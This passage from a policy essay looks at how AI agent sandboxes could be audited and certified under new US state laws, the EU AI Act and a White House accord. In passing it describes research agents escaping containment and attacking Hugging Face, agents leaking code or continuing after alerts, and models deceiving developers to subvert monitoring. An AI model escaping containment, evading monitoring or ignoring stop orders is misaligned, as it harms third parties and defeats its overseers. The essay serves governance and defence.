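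The service certificate fits best because customers rent a running sandbox, and several clauses of the specimen claim depend on how Corral operates it. The certifier could still use product evidence. If a laboratory had evaluated Firecracker, for example, the certifier could confirm that Corral used the evaluated version and concentrate on the parts Corral built itself.

### Illinois and New York

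Illinois has the only state law that makes AI developers hire outside auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). These companies train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year and assess their internal controls.

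Corral trains no models, so the law does not bind it, whatever its customers run. An audit could still cover a developer's own sandboxes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state's Senate passed, requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI had promised in such a framework that research agents could not contact the internet, an auditor would have had good reason to examine the package service through which they escaped. A promise of only "appropriate containment" would have given the auditor much less to check, a weakness that SOC 2 shares.

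The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face probably did far less harm than this, so a developer could concentrate on graver dangers and pay little attention to ordinary break-ins. It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

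Outsiders may learn little about sandboxes from the audits. Under the Senate's text, a developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but can redact it to protect cybersecurity, and the state receives the same redacted copy. A developer would likely redact any description of a weak barrier.

New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers, not sandbox providers. As of July 2026, neither New York nor California required independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Private parties can't sue under either the Illinois or the New York law, the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely on the state's attorney general or sue under another law.

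### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California passed two laws about the people who check AI systems, but neither requires a developer or platform to undergo an audit.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization", and a state agency must decide by 2028 how auditors can gain or lose it. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, lists conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity among the possible grounds for suspension. The law concerns expertise in the risks of "an AI system or model". An agent and its sandbox could reasonably count as one system, so Corral and an agent's vendor could hire a designated organisation to assess both together. The auditor would still need a standard for isolation. Under drafts summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have developed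 standards for assessing AI systems, but the final law relies on working groups to help identify them.

The final law also gives a certificate less weight in court than an early draft did. Under that draft, if a certified model caused injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The draft would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier. The final version is safer as long as no good standard for isolation exists, because a court can ask whether the auditor ever tested the sandbox.

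AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. Under the enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit after the start of 2029 without joining a state register. An audit is covered only if it assesses controls needed to comply with state law. If Corral commissioned an escape test to satisfy its customers, the testers would probably not need to register.

### The European Union and the White House accord

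Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to test the model, report serious incidents, and adequately secure the model and its physical infrastructure. A sandbox that runs an agent's code on another company's machines is not obviously part of that infrastructure, and the article does not itself require an outside audit.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of its terms as "police yourselves". AWS, which sells AgentCore, did not sign it.

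The accord nevertheless addresses the failures of 2026 more directly than any of the laws do. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Each company also promises to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work, with the results going to a board committee. A serious audit would have to examine the sandboxes where the company tests its models. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Audits might therefore differ in rigor from one company to the next, from attacking a sandbox to reading a policy about it.

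| Instrument | Whom it binds | Outside audit | Would the audit reach a sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Every year from 2028 | The developer's own, if its framework covers them |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Not required | No audit |
| California SB 813 | A state agency and the organisations it designates | Voluntary | If the client asks for it |
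| California AB 1405 | Auditors who check compliance with state law | Regulates audits without requiring any | Depends on the law that requires the audit |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Not required by the article | No audit |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Promised, with no common method | Probably, if the auditor tests the controls on hacking |

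More audit requirements may follow. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), two members of Congress have released a draft bill that would have the federal government license verification organisations and require large developers to hire them. Virginia is studying a similar system. An analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". But the federal draft also concerns model developers, and Corral will remain outside such rules unless lawmakers add a category for companies that run agents' code.

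### What buyers can demand

A government can require a certificate as a condition of purchase without regulating the whole market. FedRAMP already works this way for cloud services, and it could add a test in which an attacker starts inside a sandbox. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework proposes a procurement requirement for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this requirement and the blueprint's third-party audits depend on prerequisites that OpenAI does not state. For isolation, the missing prerequisite is a standard. An agency that required a certificate nobody issued would have to waive the requirement or stop buying.

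Private customers can ask for isolation guarantees by contract before a standard exists. The company with the overnight coding agent could write the specimen claim into its contract with Corral, with a right to see each escape test, notice of any change to the proxy, and a refund if a clause proved false. Corral might refuse a small customer but would find it harder to refuse a bank. An insurer could ask for the same evidence before covering an agent platform, and would have reason to check it carefully because it pays when the evidence is wrong.

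A contract does little to help third parties. For example, a contract between OpenAI and a sandbox provider would probably not have given Hugging Face any say in how OpenAI contained its agents.

### Who pays the assessor

Under most of these arrangements, the provider pays its assessor and chooses what to have assessed. An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The new laws limit this conflict of interest but still let developers pay their auditors. In Illinois, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. California's AB 1405 forbids auditors to assess their own work, to negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or to assign anyone whom the client employed on the same subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would also have stopped auditors from joining a client for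 a year after the audit. The final law does not, so an auditor could still be lenient with a future employer.

Under AB 1405, licensed accountants meet the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. If an accountant breaks the law, the state refers the case to the accountancy board for investigation. This avoids duplicate rules, but an accountant can be independent and still lack the skill to judge an escape test. The law requires the audit team to have the necessary expertise, although accountants can also meet that requirement by following their professional standards.

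These safeguards do less to control what an audit covers. Under AB 1405, a report must disclose anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess. Corral left its sandboxes with graphics processors out of the scope of its SOC 2 audit, and a report under AB 1405 would not have to disclose a similar omission. A standard could solve this by setting the scope itself, for example as every machine that runs customers' code.

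Other fields use stronger protections, but these have drawbacks. EU law requires listed companies to change their audit firm, ordinarily after ten years. If Corral changed testers, it would have to pay the new ones to learn its system, though they might also try attacks that the old ones had overlooked. Under Common Criteria, a national body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate, which adds cost and delay. A scheme could also charge every platform a fee and assign the testers itself, so that no tester depended on a particular client's goodwill, but platforms could then no longer choose specialists who already know their software.

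Staying independent of AI developers is expensive for an assessor when the assessment itself uses AI. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in AI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators also used a model from the same family as the attackers. They still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the free credits evidently did not keep them quiet. But few assessors could have paid that bill themselves, and a developer could withhold credits from an assessor it expected to be harsh. Developers would lose that power if a common fund paid for the credits.

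### When every company holds its own certificate

Suppose the overnight agent belongs to a vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate. The vendor runs it on Corral, which has a SOC 2 report, and Corral rents machines from a cloud provider with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The agent then pushes the company's source code to an attacker's repository on the permitted code-hosting site.

All three documents could be accurate. The vendor's agent resisted most attacks in testing, Corral's proxy allowed only listed destinations, and the cloud provider managed its risks properly. But none of the documents guaranteed that the agent would push only to the company's own repository. The company therefore needs to know who is responsible for each failure, as well as who holds each certificate.

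| Failure | Who can best prevent it | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| An agent escapes through the host's kernel | Corral | An attack from inside a sandbox |
| Someone tampers with a server's memory | The cloud provider | An audit report on its data centres |
| The agent pushes code to the wrong repository | The vendor, with a rule that names the right one | A test of that rule |
| The agent leaks a token that is valid for a year | Whoever issued the token | A list of the tokens and their expiry times |
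| A runaway agent continues after an alert | The vendor, which must give the order, and Corral, which must carry it out | A timed exercise involving both |

The certificates support a joint claim only if each assumption in one company's claim is either guaranteed by another company or checked by the customer. If Corral assumes the cloud provider controls access to its buildings, the provider's audit has to cover the buildings Corral uses. If the vendor assumes the egress allowlist is on, Corral has to guarantee that setting or the vendor has to test it.

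Versions and dates have to match too. Corral might have a claim that covers release 12 from 1 October to 30 December, while the vendor last tested its agent in July on release 11. Both results could be sound, yet nobody would have tested the agent on the release that now runs it. A joint claim also ends as soon as any part it needs expires.

A customer can't easily do this matching, because it may not know that Corral exists. The vendor is better placed to do it, because it chose Corral, can see both products' settings and can demand test results as a condition of buying from it. A scheme could therefore make the company that sells the complete service responsible for the joint claim, and let it recover its losses from a supplier whose own guarantee failed. Small vendors with little power over a large cloud provider would find this hard.

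### Compulsory certificates or voluntary disclosure

Voluntary disclosure takes little effort, and Corral could publish a seven-part claim without waiting for a standard. But a provider with a weak barrier has a reason to keep its claims vague. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees lawmakers moving from requiring companies to document their safety measures to requiring them to demonstrate that the measures work.

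Compulsory certification would burden small providers most. Suppose an escape test costs $80,000 and a law requires two a year. For a platform with annual revenue of $2 million, the tests would take 8 per cent of revenue:

160,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.08

For a platform with revenue of $2 billion, the share would be 0.008 per cent. Illinois exempts small companies by setting its threshold at $500 million, but revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a sandbox failure could do. A small platform can hold a bank's source code, and an agent that escapes its sandbox can attack anyone. Sharing test evidence would be a better way to help small platforms. Many platforms use Firecracker, so they could split the cost of testing it, and each platform would pay alone only for tests of its own proxy and settings.

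Large companies may find it cheaper to break a rule than to follow it. In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Losing a certificate that customers required could cost a platform much more.

Certification could also create false confidence. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because AI auditing lacked objective standards. Its representative warned that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. At least for isolation, that comparison supports the Chamber's objection, because accountants have detailed common rules for what a company's accounts must show, whereas two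 assessors could certify the same sandbox after entirely different tests.

That is a good reason to write the standard before making the certificate compulsory. In the meantime, lawmakers could require platforms that run customers' code on shared machines to publish their isolation claim, the date of the last escape test and what the testers attacked. Illinois already forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A similar rule for sandboxes would be easy for an honest provider to follow, and it would discourage companies from calling a breach "impossible".
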